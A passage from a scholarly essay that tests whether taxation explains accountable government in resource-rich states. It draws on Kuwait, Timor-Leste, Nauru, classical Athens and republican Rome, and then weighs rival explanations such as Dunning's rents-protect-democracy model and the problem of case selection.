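The timing supports Herb well, since Iraqi threats came just before the constitution was adopted and again just before it was restored. But Kuwait is only one country, and a foreign threat does not always help elected bodies. Bahrain's rulers have treated Iran as a reason to give their Shia majority less say. To explain why the Assembly outlived Saddam Hussein's government, which fell in 2003, Herb suggested that half a century of elections had created politicians and a national pride that would make closing it politically damaging. The emir closed it in 2024 anyway, so that explanation now looks weaker, while the idea that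 the ruling family tolerated the Assembly mainly when the family needed support from abroad looks somewhat stronger. War in the region in 2026 has not brought the Assembly back, perhaps because no neighbour is now claiming all of Kuwait.

*The Wages of Oil* also traces how each system affected the economy. The UAE's rulers, who had no parliament to constrain them, built ports, airlines and property businesses that employed foreigners, until citizens made up little more than a tenth of the population. Kuwait's deputies represented people with state jobs, who had little to gain from private firms that mostly hired foreigners, and its non-oil economy grew more slowly. The country without a strong parliament therefore had the more successful non-oil economy. This suggests that people outside the oil sector gain political influence from their work only if they are citizens, but it does not refute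 the income version of the thesis.

### Timor-Leste: changes of government on petroleum money

Timor-Leste became independent in May 2002, after 24 years of Indonesian occupation and more than two years of United Nations administration. Its 65-member parliament chooses the government, and voters elect a president separately. Petroleum revenue was small at first but soon paid for nearly all government spending. Since 2005 it has gone into a Petroleum Fund, which Norway and other donors helped design, and the government can move money from the fund into the budget only with parliament's approval.

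Elections have changed who governs Timor-Leste several times. Fretilin, the party that led the independence struggle, lost control of the government in 2007 despite winning the most seats. It returned to lead a minority government after the 2017 election, lost an early election in 2018 and later joined a different coalition. Xanana Gusmão, a former guerrilla leader and president, became prime minister again after winning the 2023 election. Voters also voted out sitting presidents in 2012 and 2022. By this test, Timor-Leste has been more accountable than Botswana was during its diamond boom.

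Timor-Leste's taxes fell as petroleum money arrived. Before 2008, the top rate on wages was 30 per cent, charged on monthly pay above US$650. A new law that year cut the rate to 10 per cent and exempted the first US$500 a month, which was more than most people earned. It also cut company tax from 30 to 10 per cent and lowered import duties. Collier's model predicts such cuts, but Timorese voters still removed governments afterwards.

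Timor-Leste's parliament has used its power over the budget mainly in fights about who should govern. In 2017 the opposition majority rejected the minority government's programme, which led to an early election. In January 2020 the largest party in the governing coalition refused to support its own government's budget. The coalition broke up, and the state ran for months on monthly instalments based on the previous year's budget. The government still depended on parliament because ministers accepted that they could not spend petroleum revenue without a vote.

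Parliament has been much less willing to limit the total. The law sets a guideline for annual withdrawals of 3 per cent of estimated petroleum wealth, but the government can take more if it explains why, and has done so in most years since 2009. For 2026 ministers set a spending ceiling of US$1.85 billion and three months later proposed US$2.29 billion, 24 per cent more, according to La'o Hamutuk's *2026 General State Budget* (2025), a running record by a Timorese research group. Members proposed 89 amendments, and parliament voted down nearly all of them. In the final vote 23 opposition members abstained and nobody voted against.

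People outside parliament have sometimes been stricter. In September 2025 students in Dili, the capital, protested against a plan to buy a new car for every member of parliament. Parliament cancelled the purchase and agreed to end lifetime pensions for former members. Probably few of the students paid income tax. Like the Norwegians who complained about the oil fund, they were scrutinising money that had not come out of their pay. This is weak evidence against Collier's model.

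Timor-Leste's petroleum production has stopped. The last major field, Bayu-Undan, closed in June 2025, according to Macao News, and its intended replacement, Greater Sunrise, remains undeveloped. The petroleum fund held US$18.91 billion in late 2025 (Boavida 2026), enough for about eight years of spending at the 2026 level, not counting investment returns. The Government of Timor-Leste's *Budget Strategy Statement for FY 2026* (2025) warns that the fund could be empty by 2035 if heavy withdrawals continue.

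If the bargaining argument is right, taxpayers should gain influence as the fund runs down, and the government plans to introduce VAT from 2027. But taxes cannot replace much of the money. Public spending equals more than 90 per cent of GDP. Collecting 20 per cent of GDP in tax, more than the world average, would cover less than a quarter of current spending, and GDP would shrink as spending fell. Timor-Leste will probably have to make deep cuts or find new petroleum or aid, whatever taxes people agree to pay.

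Timor-Leste's government has shown faint signs of restraint. When the war in the Middle East raised fuel prices in 2026, the government asked parliament for another US$101 million. In a speech published by the Government of Timor-Leste (2026), Gusmão promised that none of it would come from extra withdrawals. The money came from unspent balances and higher domestic revenue, according to Tatoli's *President Ramos Horta promulgates 2026 amended state budget* (2026). The country has kept holding elections through twenty years of abundant money, but its politicians have not yet had to compete for votes while cutting most of the budget.

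### Nauru: presidents removed, savings lost

Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, became independent in 1968 with about 3,000 indigenous citizens and some of the world's richest phosphate. Two years later it took over the mines from a company owned by the Australian, British and New Zealand governments. For a time its income per person was among the highest in the world. The government provided free health care and schooling and charged no income tax. Landowners also received royalties.

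Nauruans elected an 18-member parliament at least every three years, with about one member for every 170 citizens. Parliament chose the president from among its members and could dismiss him by majority vote, which gave elected members strong control over who governed. Hammer DeRoburt, the first president, lost office in 1976, returned in 1978 and was finally removed by a vote of no confidence in 1989. The administration changed 17 times between then and 2011.

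Nauru's elected bodies did not protect its phosphate money. Part of the income went into trust funds meant to support Nauruans once mining ended, and around 1990 the funds were worth more than A$1 billion. Governments borrowed heavily against these assets to cover deficits. They ran an airline with more seats than the island could fill and put money into hotels, office buildings and a 1993 London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that soon closed. Some of the rest was lost to fraud. In 2004 creditors seized the country's Australian properties, including a tower in Melbourne, and most of the savings were gone.

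Frequent changes of president may have made this worse. A president who could fall within months had little reason to refuse an ally's request or stop borrowing for the sake of people living in 2010. Members of parliament also lacked information, since governments rarely published proper accounts of the trusts. The absence of taxes probably reduced demand for such accounts, because losses in Melbourne or London did not raise anyone's tax bill. But the lack of taxes cannot be the whole explanation, since Kuwait's citizens paid no income tax either, and their fund grew despite being even more secretive. Nauru also had very few people with experience of managing a billion dollars, and it relied on outside advisers, some of them dishonest.

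Australia has since become the main source of revenue. From 2001 to 2008, and again from 2012, it paid Nauru to hold people who had tried to reach Australia by boat. Like phosphate income, these payments come from outside the population, though they are not resource rent. In many years they have supplied around half of revenue or more, and foreign fishing fleets have paid much of the rest. Nauru first taxed wages in 2014, and much of the new revenue probably came from people working at the Australian detention centre.

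Accountability weakened while this money was coming in. In 2014 the government dismissed the country's magistrate, barred the chief justice from returning and raised the fee for a journalist's visa from A$200 to A$8,000. Parliament suspended several opposition members. Yet voters unseated President Baron Waqa in 2019, and parliament dismissed a later president, Russ Kun, in 2023. As in the phosphate years, the power to remove leaders held up better than scrutiny of what they did in office.

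The bargaining model describes Nauru's recent politics rather well if Australia, rather than Nauru's own population, takes the place of the taxpayer. Australia can withhold its money, and when it closed the centre in 2008, Nauru lost a large part of its income. In a treaty signed in December 2024, Australia promised A$100 million in budget support and A$40 million for policing over five years. In return, Nauru gave Australia a say over its agreements with other countries on security, banking and telecommunications. In 2025 Australia agreed to pay another A$408 million upfront, and about A$70 million a year afterwards, for Nauru to accept non-citizens whom Australia wanted to remove.

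### Small populations, foreign protectors and foreign workers

Nauru's example is hard to apply to a larger country. Nauru's members of parliament are likely to be related to many of their voters, and a handful of members can bring down a president by changing sides. Kuwait's electorate was also small at first, with fewer than 20,000 men entitled to vote in 1963 and no women until 2005. Timor-Leste is a better precedent because it has about as many people as Trinidad and Tobago, though it is still small.

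All three relied on outsiders for their security. British troops deterred Iraq from invading Kuwait in 1961, and an American-led coalition expelled the Iraqi army in 1991. Nauru depends on Australia for defence and has no army that could seize its phosphate money. In Timor-Leste, a dispute over soldiers' treatment in 2006 turned into fighting that killed more than 30 people and drove about 150,000 from their homes. The prime minister resigned, and Australian-led troops restored order. The government later used petroleum money to pay the dismissed soldiers and the displaced families, which probably helped to keep the peace. Without the foreign troops, elections might have ended before that money could help.

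International supervision also helped Timor-Leste establish elected government. The United Nations organised its first election in 2001 and kept a mission there until the end of 2012. Supervision explains less of what happened later, since parties accepted defeat in parliamentary or presidential elections in 2017, 2018, 2022 and 2023 without a UN mission in the country. Donors could still have punished a government for cancelling an election, but Timor-Leste had billions in its own fund and was therefore less vulnerable to donor pressure than most poor countries are.

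Migrant labour raises a different problem, because the people whose work these economies needed had no say in government. About two-thirds of Kuwait's residents are foreigners, who do most of the private sector's work. They cannot vote, and the state can deport them. Nauru's mines likewise relied largely on workers from other Pacific islands and China. Most voters paid little tax and did work that the rulers could have managed without for a time. Kuwait nevertheless had a working Assembly for about 50 of the 61 years between 1963 and 2024, though it made ministers answer only to Kuwaitis, who were a minority of the population for most of that period.

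## Athens and Rome: citizens who paid little regular tax

Classical Athens, like Kuwait and Nauru, ran its government largely on money that most of its citizens did not pay. Few Athenian citizens ever paid a direct tax, but they did much of their own fighting and had more direct power than the voters of any modern state. From 508 BC to 322 BC, with two short interruptions, adult male citizens voted in person on laws and wars, and they chose juries and most officials by lot.

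### What Athens lived on

The Athenians counted large sums in talents. A talent was about 26 kilograms of silver, or 6,000 drachmas, and a skilled worker earned about one drachma a day. According to the Athenian writer Xenophon, the city's income was 1,000 talents a year around 431 BC, when the Peloponnesian War against Sparta began. *Athenian Taxation from the Pisistratids to Lycurgus 550-325 BC* (Fawcett 2006) combines such statements with inscriptions to estimate the city's income for two years a century apart.

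| Income in talents | 428 BC | 328 BC |
|---|---|---|
| Tribute and other income from the empire | 600 | none |
| State property, silver mines and court fees | 400 | 500 |
| Harbour dues | probably within the 400 | 300 |
| Tax on silver production | probably within the 400 | 40 |
| Tax on resident foreigners | probably within the 400 | 20 |
| Levies on property and smaller taxes | 200 | 65 |
| Confiscations and gifts | no estimate | 275 |
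| Reserves and loans | 300 | none |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,200 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The 400 talents for 428 BC is Xenophon's total minus imperial income, so it should include ordinary taxes as well. Citizens paid some of those taxes indirectly, because a 2 per cent duty on imports and exports raised market prices. The main regular tax on individuals fell on resident foreigners, at 12 drachmas a year for a man and 6 for an independent woman.

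Athens also had a resource windfall. In 483 BC the mines at Laurium were producing unusually large amounts of silver, and one proposal was to give every citizen ten drachmas, which would have cost about 50 talents. The assembly voted to build warships instead. This gave Athens 200 warships, the largest fleet any Greek city had yet owned, according to *Public Finance and War in Ancient Greece* (Pritchard 2018).

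The tribute began in 478 BC as a shared fund for an Athenian-led war against Persia. Athens then used the fleet to stop its allies from leaving. Gabrielsen treats tribute as another word for tax, which would make Athens a "tax state" by 454 BC. But the cities that paid it had no vote in the Athenian assembly, and most no longer had a navy to resist with. To an Athenian citizen, tribute was closer to oil revenue than to a tax, because the assembly could spend it without asking him for money.

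Athens had to bargain with its allies only after it became weaker. Sparta dismantled the Athenian empire in 404 BC. When Athens sought new allies in the 370s, it promised not to demand tribute, and it let a council of the allies approve each city's contribution and how the money was spent. These contributions came to only about 60 talents a year in the 340s. This fits the bargaining model well, since the allies gained control over the money once they were free to refuse.

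### What rich citizens paid

Athens took money from its rich citizens in two ways. The eisphora was an occasional levy on their property, usually for war. It raised 200 talents in 428 BC, and Fawcett reproduces a list of 17 levies between 395 and 338 BC. Rich men also had to perform liturgies, which were public services at their own expense, such as paying for a festival chorus or commanding a warship for a year and covering its running costs apart from the crew's wages. A warship cost its commander about a talent, or 20 years' wages for a skilled worker. Fawcett puts the cost of all liturgies at nearly 100 talents a year.

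If paying tax brings influence, these men should have had the most. They supplied many of the generals and leading speakers, but a man who paid nothing had the same vote in the assembly as a man who paid a talent. Poorer citizens also received public money. Athens paid for jury service and public office from the 450s BC, and for attending the assembly from the 390s. Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps* puts jury pay at no more than 150 talents a year for 6,000 jurors. By 440 BC about 20,000 citizens benefited from some form of state pay, according to *Military commitments and political bargaining in ancient Greece* (Scheidel 2005). Most employed Kuwaitis also live on state pay, but Athens paid many of these citizens to judge cases and run the government.

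In 411 BC, two years after Athens lost a huge expedition in Sicily, a group of oligarchs seized power. Scheidel suggests reading the coup as bargaining by the cavalry and heavy infantry, who had suffered most of the casualties and paid the levies. The oligarchs held power for only a few months, partly because the fleet's crews would not accept them.

### Did rowing give poorer citizens power?

The best-known explanation for poorer citizens' influence is that Athens needed them to row its warships. Each ship carried 200 men, whose wages totaled a talent a month. A fifth-century critic of democracy, known as the Old Oligarch, conceded that the common people deserved their privileges because they drove the ships and gave the city its power. On this view, military service gave them the kind of influence that paying taxes gave English merchants.

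Rosenbloom (2024), in *Naval Service and Political Power in Classical Athens*, disputes much of this, but elsewhere accepts that the fleet and democracy were linked, and the events of 411 BC are the best evidence for it. The fleet was at the island of Samos when the oligarchs took over. Its crews set up a democratic government and removed commanders they suspected of siding with the coup. By withholding the fleet, they left the oligarchs with little hope of keeping the empire. Athens was a full democracy again by 410 BC.

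Scheidel also describes a period of about 150 years when wars and democratic reforms followed each other closely. In 462 BC, for example, reformers stripped the Areopagus, a council of former magistrates, of most of its powers, and Athens immediately expanded its military campaigns. He accepts that this sequence does not prove that either caused the other.

Other cities had strong fleets without democracy. Corinth sent 40 warships against Persia and Aegina had up to 70, yet both seem to have been oligarchies. Scheidel compares 20 city-state cultures, from Sumer to the Aztecs, and finds that at least 16 seem to have mobilised large numbers of ordinary men at some point. Of those 16, 44 per cent were monarchies, so rulers can evidently get people to fight without giving them a vote.

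Many Athenian rowers were foreigners or slaves rather than citizens, and the city relied on them more over time. Late in the fifth century, slaves made up over half the rowers on some ships. Rosenbloom argues that poorer citizens gained power between 462 and 411 BC by serving as jurors and voting, which they could not do while they were at sea. The assembly already had real power in 508 BC, a generation before Athens built its large fleet. Rowing probably helped poorer citizens defend their democracy more than it helped create it.

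### Democracy without the empire

Athenian democracy survived the loss of the empire, which suggests that it did not depend on tribute. Tribute paid mainly for war. Athens spent an average of 1,500 talents a year on the first ten years of the Peloponnesian War, ten times what it spent on running the democracy, by Pritchard's estimate. That implies the democracy needed about 150 talents a year, which the 400 talents raised at home could have covered.

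Sparta captured the last of the Athenian fleet in 405 BC and then backed an oligarchy in Athens. Exiled democrats overthrew the oligarchy in 403 BC. Athens had only about twelve warships by then, so the rowers' ability to stop the fleet cannot explain the return of democracy. But many of the exiles were poor men who fought on land, so their willingness to fight still mattered.

The restored democracy lasted about 80 years. In the 370s and 360s it spent around 500 talents a year on its armed forces. It raised the money from levies on the rich, allied contributions, plunder and what Pritchard calls a protection racket, in which merchant ships paid the Athenian fleet to leave them alone. Fawcett estimates that taxes supplied about a third of the city's income by 328 BC. These taxes fell mostly on trade, foreigners and the rich, and most citizens still paid no direct tax, though a defender of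 the revenue version of the taxed-economy thesis could say that taxes had replaced tribute.

Historians disagree about whether ordinary citizens had as much power under the restored democracy as before. According to *The Public Payment of Magistrates* (2014), Hansen holds that it curtailed the people's power, while Harris and Ober hold that it gave the people more power over the laws and widened what their courts could judge.

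Macedon defeated Athens in 322 BC and imposed a settlement that took the vote from more than half the citizens. Athenians briefly restored democracy in 318, 307, 288 and 229 BC, according to Lane (2026), although Athens was no longer a major naval power. Foreign armies influenced these changes much more than taxes did.

### Rome's levy for soldiers' pay

Rome is a more useful test because its citizens paid a direct tax and later stopped. This tax, the tributum, was a levy on property that paid the infantry. Rome collected it almost every year because it was almost always at war. Tan (2022), in *Political Cohesion and Fiscal Systems in the Roman Republic*, cites estimates of 0.2 to 0.46 per cent of a citizen's total property a year. The state had hardly any tax officials. Rich landowners called tribuni aerarii paid the local soldiers out of their own estates and recovered the money from their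 neighbours.

A war could therefore stall if either the taxpayers or the collectors refused to cooperate. In the late fifth century BC a small group of families, the patricians, held almost all the highest posts and excluded other citizens, the plebeians. In 401 BC, five years after the levy began, plebeian leaders blocked its collection during a war. Four of the six military commanders for the following year were plebeians. After another boycott in 396 BC, plebeians held five of the six posts.

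This is very close to the bargaining model, if it happened. The account comes from Livy, who wrote nearly 400 years later and may not have had reliable information. The winners were wealthy plebeians, who collected the tax and wanted high office for themselves. Tan thinks the levy probably made small farmers more dependent on rich neighbours, because the farmers owed them another payment every year.

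### What changed after 167 BC?

Rome suspended the tributum in 167 BC, after conquering Macedon and seizing the royal treasure. Its revenue then came almost entirely from customs dues, sales taxes and payments from peoples overseas. Tan thinks the levy ended because a system that landowners ran in their own districts no longer suited long campaigns from Portugal to Turkey, and because those landowners could make more money in the provinces. Tan does not think the elite ended it to stop depending on taxpayers.

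Tan's book *Power and Public Finance at Rome* (2017) examines the political effects. Roman aristocrats wanted wars, and citizens' taxes paid the soldiers, so leaders needed taxpayers' consent. Once the empire provided the money, leaders could fund their policies without that consent. Tan (2011), in *Competition Between Public and Private Revenues in Roman Social and Political History*, calls the untaxed citizens "effectively disenfranchised". They could not stop aristocrats from enriching themselves at the state's expense, and poorer people came to rely on powerful patrons instead of public institutions. Eventually a few men had more resources than the state, and competition between them brought down the Republic.

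Tiberius Gracchus, an elected tribune, passed a law to redistribute public land, and a group of senators and their followers killed him in 133 BC. His brother Gaius, also a reformer, died in another political massacre in 121 BC, and thousands of the brothers' supporters also died. Tan suggests that leaders took a harder line because they no longer relied on citizens' taxes.

But Roman voters also gained rights after the tax ended. A series of laws from 139 BC introduced the secret ballot, which made it harder for patrons to control votes, and in 123 BC Gaius Gracchus persuaded the assembly to provide cheap grain. Scheidel attributes the handouts of the Republic's last century to growing competition for votes. Politicians had to work so hard for citizens' votes that those citizens were hardly disenfranchised, although a reformer who won their support could lose his life.

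Scheidel also believes that concessions to citizens in return for military support stopped around 300 BC, long before the tax ended, because Rome was giving citizenship to people across Italy. Eventually up to three-quarters of citizens lived outside the area around the city. These citizens had to serve in the army but had almost no part in politics, so the aristocracy could find soldiers without offering voters anything new. Tan, however, argues that taxpayers could still influence decisions about war and peace. In 200 BC, for example, the assembly rejected a war against Macedon, but approved it when the consul called a second vote.

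Historians have several other explanations for the Republic's collapse, most of which involve the army. Rome had tried to keep military commands short, because a successful general with loyal troops was a danger to his peers. Distant wars led to longer commands, and soldiers came to rely on their general for plunder and land. Sulla marched his army on Rome in 88 BC. Julius Caesar, who had commanded in Gaul for nine years, invaded Italy in 49 BC. Earlier, in 91 BC, Rome's Italian allies had rebelled after fighting in its wars for generations without a vote, and Rome granted them citizenship to end the revolt.

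Conquest led to the long commands, the private fortunes and the end of the tax, so it is very hard to tell how much the end of the tax contributed by itself. Tan is probably right that it weakened one restraint on the elite, but it is not clear that keeping a levy of less than half a per cent would have kept Caesar's legions loyal to the Senate.

Control over money from abroad may explain more of the difference between the two cities. Athenian generals also plundered and extorted, but the assembly authorised this, and they had to account for the proceeds and hand over any surplus when they came home. A citizen in the fleet was therefore working for an assembly in which he could vote. Roman commanders, Pritchard notes, came to treat such money as their own, and a soldier's best hope of reward was often his general's success.

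### Farmers, slaves and subjects

Revenue from outside supported both states, while most people lived from farming, crafts or trade. The 1,000 talents that Athens received around 431 BC would have paid about 20,000 skilled workers for 300 days, but probably well over 100,000 people worked in its territory. Athens and Rome are therefore examples of governments that did not need to tax most of their citizens, and both satisfy the income version of the thesis.

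Citizens also made heavy sacrifices that do not appear in the financial accounts. Scheidel cites an estimate that Athens lost about 40 per cent of its adult male citizens during the Peloponnesian War. A government that asks for sacrifices on that scale depends on its citizens whether or not it taxes them, so Athens is a poor guide to a state that needs neither money nor service from its citizens.

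Slaves and subject peoples bore much of the remaining cost. Slaves dug the silver at Laurium, and most historians' estimates put the number of slaves in all Athenian territory between 60,000 and 100,000. Slaves, resident foreigners and citizen women could not vote. Rome's provinces kept paying after its citizens had stopped. Provincials who accused a governor of extortion had to bring their case to Rome, where the jurors were senators or, after Gaius Gracchus's reforms, other rich Romans.

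## What the cases show together

The table classifies each case by its situation when resource money was plentiful. A non-resource economy is "large" if the resource produced less than half of national income in most of those years. Tax reliance is "high" if taxes outside the resource sector supplied clearly more than half of revenue. For Athens and Rome, income from their empires counts as resource money. "Before the rents" means before the money became important, which could be long after production began. Trinidad, for example, had produced oil for decades before the boom of the 1970s.

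| Case | Non-resource economy | Tax reliance | Accountable before the rents? | Could people remove leaders afterwards? | Could they control the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Large | High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile, copper | Large | High | To a small electorate | Yes, except 1973–90 | Mostly, since 1990 |
| Chile, nitrate | Probably large | About half | To a small electorate | Only a small electorate could | Yes, through Congress |
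| Trinidad and Tobago | Large | About half | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Botswana | Large | Low | Yes, briefly | Unproven until 2024 | Poorly |
| Guyana | Small | Just under half | Yes, but shakily | Too early to tell | Partly |
| Timor-Leste | Large on paper | Very low | Barely | Yes | Partly |
| Nauru | Probably small | Almost none | Barely | Yes | No |
| Kuwait | Small in the 1970s, larger since | Almost none | No | Ministers only, until 2024 | Hardly |
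| Equatorial Guinea | Small in the boom | Very low | No | No | No |
| Athens | Large | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rome after 167 BC | Large | Very low | Partly | Partly | Hardly |

### Was a taxed economy necessary?

Chile and Trinidad and Tobago contradict the labour-tax version of the thesis, since both have elected governments that raise little from labour taxes. Even Norway may not have met the labour-tax condition before oil.

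Timor-Leste is the strongest evidence against the revenue version. Schmoll and Swenson (2023), in *Avoiding the Political Resource Curse*, report that petroleum money paid for an average of 85 per cent of state spending between 2008 and 2022. Yet elections kept changing who governed. Botswana and Nauru are weaker evidence against it, because Botswana's ruling party lost only after diamond revenue had shrunk and Nauru is tiny.

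The income version is harder to contradict, because few countries have earned most of their income from a resource for long. Even in Timor-Leste, oil averaged only about 40 per cent of GDP. But growth outside the oil sector came close to zero in years when government spending stopped growing, so a large part of the other 60 per cent depended on petroleum money. If the income version requires people to be able to earn a living without the ruler, Timor-Leste probably contradicts it, although many Timorese live by farming and need the state less than these figures imply. If only GDP shares count, Nauru is the one likely counterexample.

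Kuwait fits the income version slightly better, since the ruling family reopened the Assembly in 1981, the year oil rents fell below half of GDP. This may be a coincidence, because the Assembly was also open when rents peaked in 1974.

A taxed economy was not enough on its own. Chile had one throughout Pinochet's dictatorship, and Guyana's government still got most of its revenue from taxes when officials tried to reverse the 2020 election. These cases don't rule out the weaker claim that taxes help.

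### Removing leaders and controlling money

If accountability means only that voters can remove a government, several countries achieved it with little tax revenue. The cases support the thesis better if accountability also means control over public money. Norway and democratic Chile relied mainly on taxes, and their parliaments controlled most of what the state spent. No modern state in the table that relied mainly on rents had as much public control over spending. Athens did, but its citizens sat on the juries and ran the government themselves.

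Timor-Leste shows how much the two kinds of accountability can differ. The Petroleum Fund paid out nothing in its first two years. Rival parties called the Fretilin government too cautious, and the coalition that replaced it after the 2007 election had promised to reject the spending limit. Voters thus got a government that spent more freely. Since at least 2010, the country has spent more on cash payments to veterans of the independence struggle than on health. Veterans are an influential group of voters, so these payments may partly be a response to voters rather than a failure of elections.

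It is hard to know how much of the difference in control comes from taxes, because Norway and Chile also had long-established courts and experienced auditors, which Timor-Leste and Nauru lacked. And many poor countries without oil waste their tax revenue.

### Institutions that came before the rents

If earlier institutions explain the exceptions, rents should do little harm to an existing democracy but should help an existing dictatorship last. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, derive this prediction from earlier theories, including revenue bargaining. In a dictatorship, rents let the ruler avoid bargaining with citizens over taxes, which might have produced elections and an independent parliament. Where these already exist, the rents come too late to prevent them. Taxation could therefore have mattered when the institutions formed, even if it mattered little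 once the rents arrived.

Norway, Trinidad and Tobago and Equatorial Guinea all fit this prediction, but Timor-Leste does not. In 1999, the last year of Indonesian rule, V-Dem's experts gave it 0.09 for electoral democracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The Indonesian administrators then left, and many state institutions still did not exist at independence in 2002. Kuwait also fits poorly, because it acquired an elected Assembly after it became rich from oil.

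### Dunning's case that rents can protect democracy

Thad Dunning, in *Crude Democracy* (2008), agrees that rents replace taxes but argues that this can help democracy survive. In his theory, the threat to democracy comes from rich people who may support a coup because they fear that a poor majority will tax them heavily.

Dunning models this as a game in which the majority first decides how to distribute the rents and how much to tax incomes outside the resource sector. The rich then decide whether to support a coup, which would let them change both policies but could also put them in prison or exile. Rents make a coup more attractive because whoever governs controls the money, but also less attractive because the majority can pay for public services while taxing the rich less.

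Suppose the rich earn 100 outside the resource sector, pay 40 in tax, and consider the risks of a coup as bad as losing 30. A coup that abolished the tax would gain them 40, so they support one. Now suppose the state receives 30 in rents and cuts their tax to 10. A coup would save them 10 in tax and give them the rents, but if they had to spend 20 of those rents on the army and other allies, they would gain only 20 in total, so they would be better off accepting democracy.

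Where there is little else to tax, rents instead make a coup more attractive to the rich. If the rich earn 10 and pay 4 in tax, a coup that ended the tax would gain them 4. Rents of 30 might remove the tax altogether, but a coup would now bring them 10 in rents after they had paid their allies. The effect also depends on how much of the rents the plotters could keep. In the first example, if they kept all 30, a coup would again be worth 40.

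Dunning expects rents to support democracy where the non-resource economy is large and unequal. In a more equal country, the majority has less to gain from taxing the rich, so rents do less to reassure the rich.

In the taxed-economy thesis, a large non-resource economy helps democracy because the government has to tax it, while in Dunning's theory it helps because resource rents let the government tax it less. Chile and Botswana fit both theories, since each had a large and unequal non-resource economy.

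A fall in rents is a better test. According to the bargaining argument, the government should then need taxpayers more and concede more to them. Dunning's theory implies that the government will tax the rich more, which makes a coup more likely. His main example is Venezuela, which stayed democratic in the 1960s and 1970s while coups ended democracy in much of South America. It became less stable after its oil revenue fell sharply in the 1980s.

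The evidence from the other cases is mixed. Chile's military intervened in 1924, months after the country introduced a new income tax, as nitrate revenue faltered. The timing fits Dunning's argument, but the officers also had their own grievances. In Trinidad and Tobago in the 1980s and Botswana in 2024, voters replaced the government during a slump, and the rich did not stage a coup.

Schafer (2017), in *Resource Wealth and Democracy*, questions two of Dunning's assumptions. One is that the rich control the army, but officers often act in their own interest, and Peru's military government of the late 1960s increased redistribution. The other is that democracies redistribute more than dictatorships. Schafer cites Haggard and Kaufman, who found that conflict over redistribution drove fewer than a third of the democratic collapses they studied.

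Timor-Leste is a problem for Dunning's theory as well. In 2014 it depended heavily on oil and had one of the world's more equal income distributions, so the theory would predict that rents favour authoritarian rule there.

Dunning's theory also concerns the survival of democracy more than its quality. *Is oil bad for democracy* (2011), a review of Dunning's book, warns that a democracy supported by rents may still be corrupt and irresponsible, and Dunning briefly makes the same point himself.

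### Organised groups and committed parties

Accountability might instead depend on whether people can act together. If so, it should survive where unions, merchants or parties are strong, however the state raises its money. Oil workers in Trinidad and copper workers in Chile fit this explanation, but Gulf merchants do not, since they were powerful in Bahrain and Dubai as well as in Kuwait.

Timor-Leste had neither a strong business class nor a strong working class, so Schmoll and Swenson give much of the credit to its political parties. Their leaders had promised democracy during the independence struggle, and no party could dominate the others. Fretilin won the most seats in 2001 but could not write the constitution alone. In 2015 the two largest parties formed a coalition that could have shared the petroleum money indefinitely, but they competed against each other again in 2017.

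In *Ballots over Barrels* (2026), Swenson and Schmoll attribute Guyana's fragile democracy to ethnic division, winner-take-all electoral rules and parties with little commitment to democracy. They argue that oil did not cause these problems. Timor-Leste's parties have accepted defeat more readily than Guyana's, even though Guyana had a working tax system and decades of elections before its oil money arrived and Timor-Leste had hardly any of either. Neither a taxed non-resource economy nor earlier institutions can easily explain this difference.

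The problem with explaining democracy by the parties' commitment to it is that the best evidence of commitment, a party leaving office after it loses, is also the outcome to be explained. Schmoll and Swenson also use expert ratings, in which Fretilin scored 3.23 out of 4 for its commitment to political pluralism in 2001. But the experts gave these scores years later, when they could already have known that Fretilin had accepted defeat.

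### Small states and foreign protectors

If small size is what matters, small countries should keep holding elections whether they are rich or poor, taxed or untaxed. Nauru did so after its phosphate money ran out. Democratic Audit's *Democracy can and does take root in poor countries* (2014) counts about 200 elections in 13 Pacific island countries since the 1960s. Fiji and Solomon Islands, which are larger and have more resources, have had the most trouble sustaining democracy.

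But Equatorial Guinea is small too, and so is Brunei, an oil-rich sultanate on Borneo. Brunei also shows that a foreign protector may defend the ruler instead of the voters. In 1962 a party that wanted an elected government won the district council elections by a landslide. The sultan would not cooperate with it, the party rebelled, and British troops put down the revolt.

### Why the cases cannot decide between them

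When oil money reached Norway, the country already had an old parliament, high taxes, strong unions, a small population and powerful allies. Its success therefore fits almost every explanation except perhaps Dunning's, since Norwegian incomes were fairly equal. Equatorial Guinea had a small population but none of Norway's other advantages, so comparing the two countries cannot show which of those advantages mattered.

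The effects of taxation and institutions are especially hard to separate. A state needs competent officials and courts both to collect taxes fairly and to restrain its rulers. An accountable government may also be more likely to keep taxing people after resource rents arrive, so high tax reliance may be partly a result of accountability.

The most useful cases would combine early elections, few taxpayers and large rents. Botswana, Timor-Leste and Nauru come closest, but all three have small populations, and Timor-Leste and Nauru also relied on foreign protection. A country that had a broad tax system but no accountable institutions when its first large rents arrived would be just as useful, but none of these cases fits.

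Another problem is that Norway, Botswana and Chile are famous because they succeeded. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrates the danger of studying only successes, using the claim that repressing labour helps poor countries grow. Scholars had supported this claim by citing Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and tightly controlled workers. Geddes scored many more developing countries from 1, for free unions, to 4, for severe repression, and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Slow-growing countries repressed labour as often as fast-growing ones, and repression accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in growth, compared with 56 per cent among East Asian countries alone.

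The non-resource economy's share of GDP does little to distinguish the countries that escaped the resource curse from those that did not. Norway, Botswana and Chile all earned most of their income outside the resource sector, but so have Saudi Arabia and Kuwait in recent years. Government reliance on taxing the non-resource economy distinguishes the two groups better, though Botswana held competitive elections for decades without relying on such taxes.

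The best-known failures are not a representative group either. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), argue that the small Gulf monarchies are a case of survivorship bias, and that evidence for a political resource curse disappears once they correct for it. Some small monarchies might not exist as separate countries without oil. Brunei stayed out of Malaysia in 1963 largely because its sultan did not want to share the oil revenue. If it had joined, there would be one fewer oil-rich autocracy. Indonesia and Mexico rarely appear on lists of countries that escaped the curse, although both were major oil producers that became democracies around the end of the twentieth century after long periods of authoritarian government.

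One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that taxes were necessary, however researchers found it. But the cases in the table were chosen with their political outcomes in mind, so counting them can't show how much taxes help. Estimating that requires countries chosen without regard to how their politics turned out.

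## What comparisons across many countries show

Statistical studies avoid hand-picked cases by including every country with usable data. They have other problems, because researchers cannot assign oil to countries at random. Most of the main studies since 2001 were designed to correct a fault in earlier ones.

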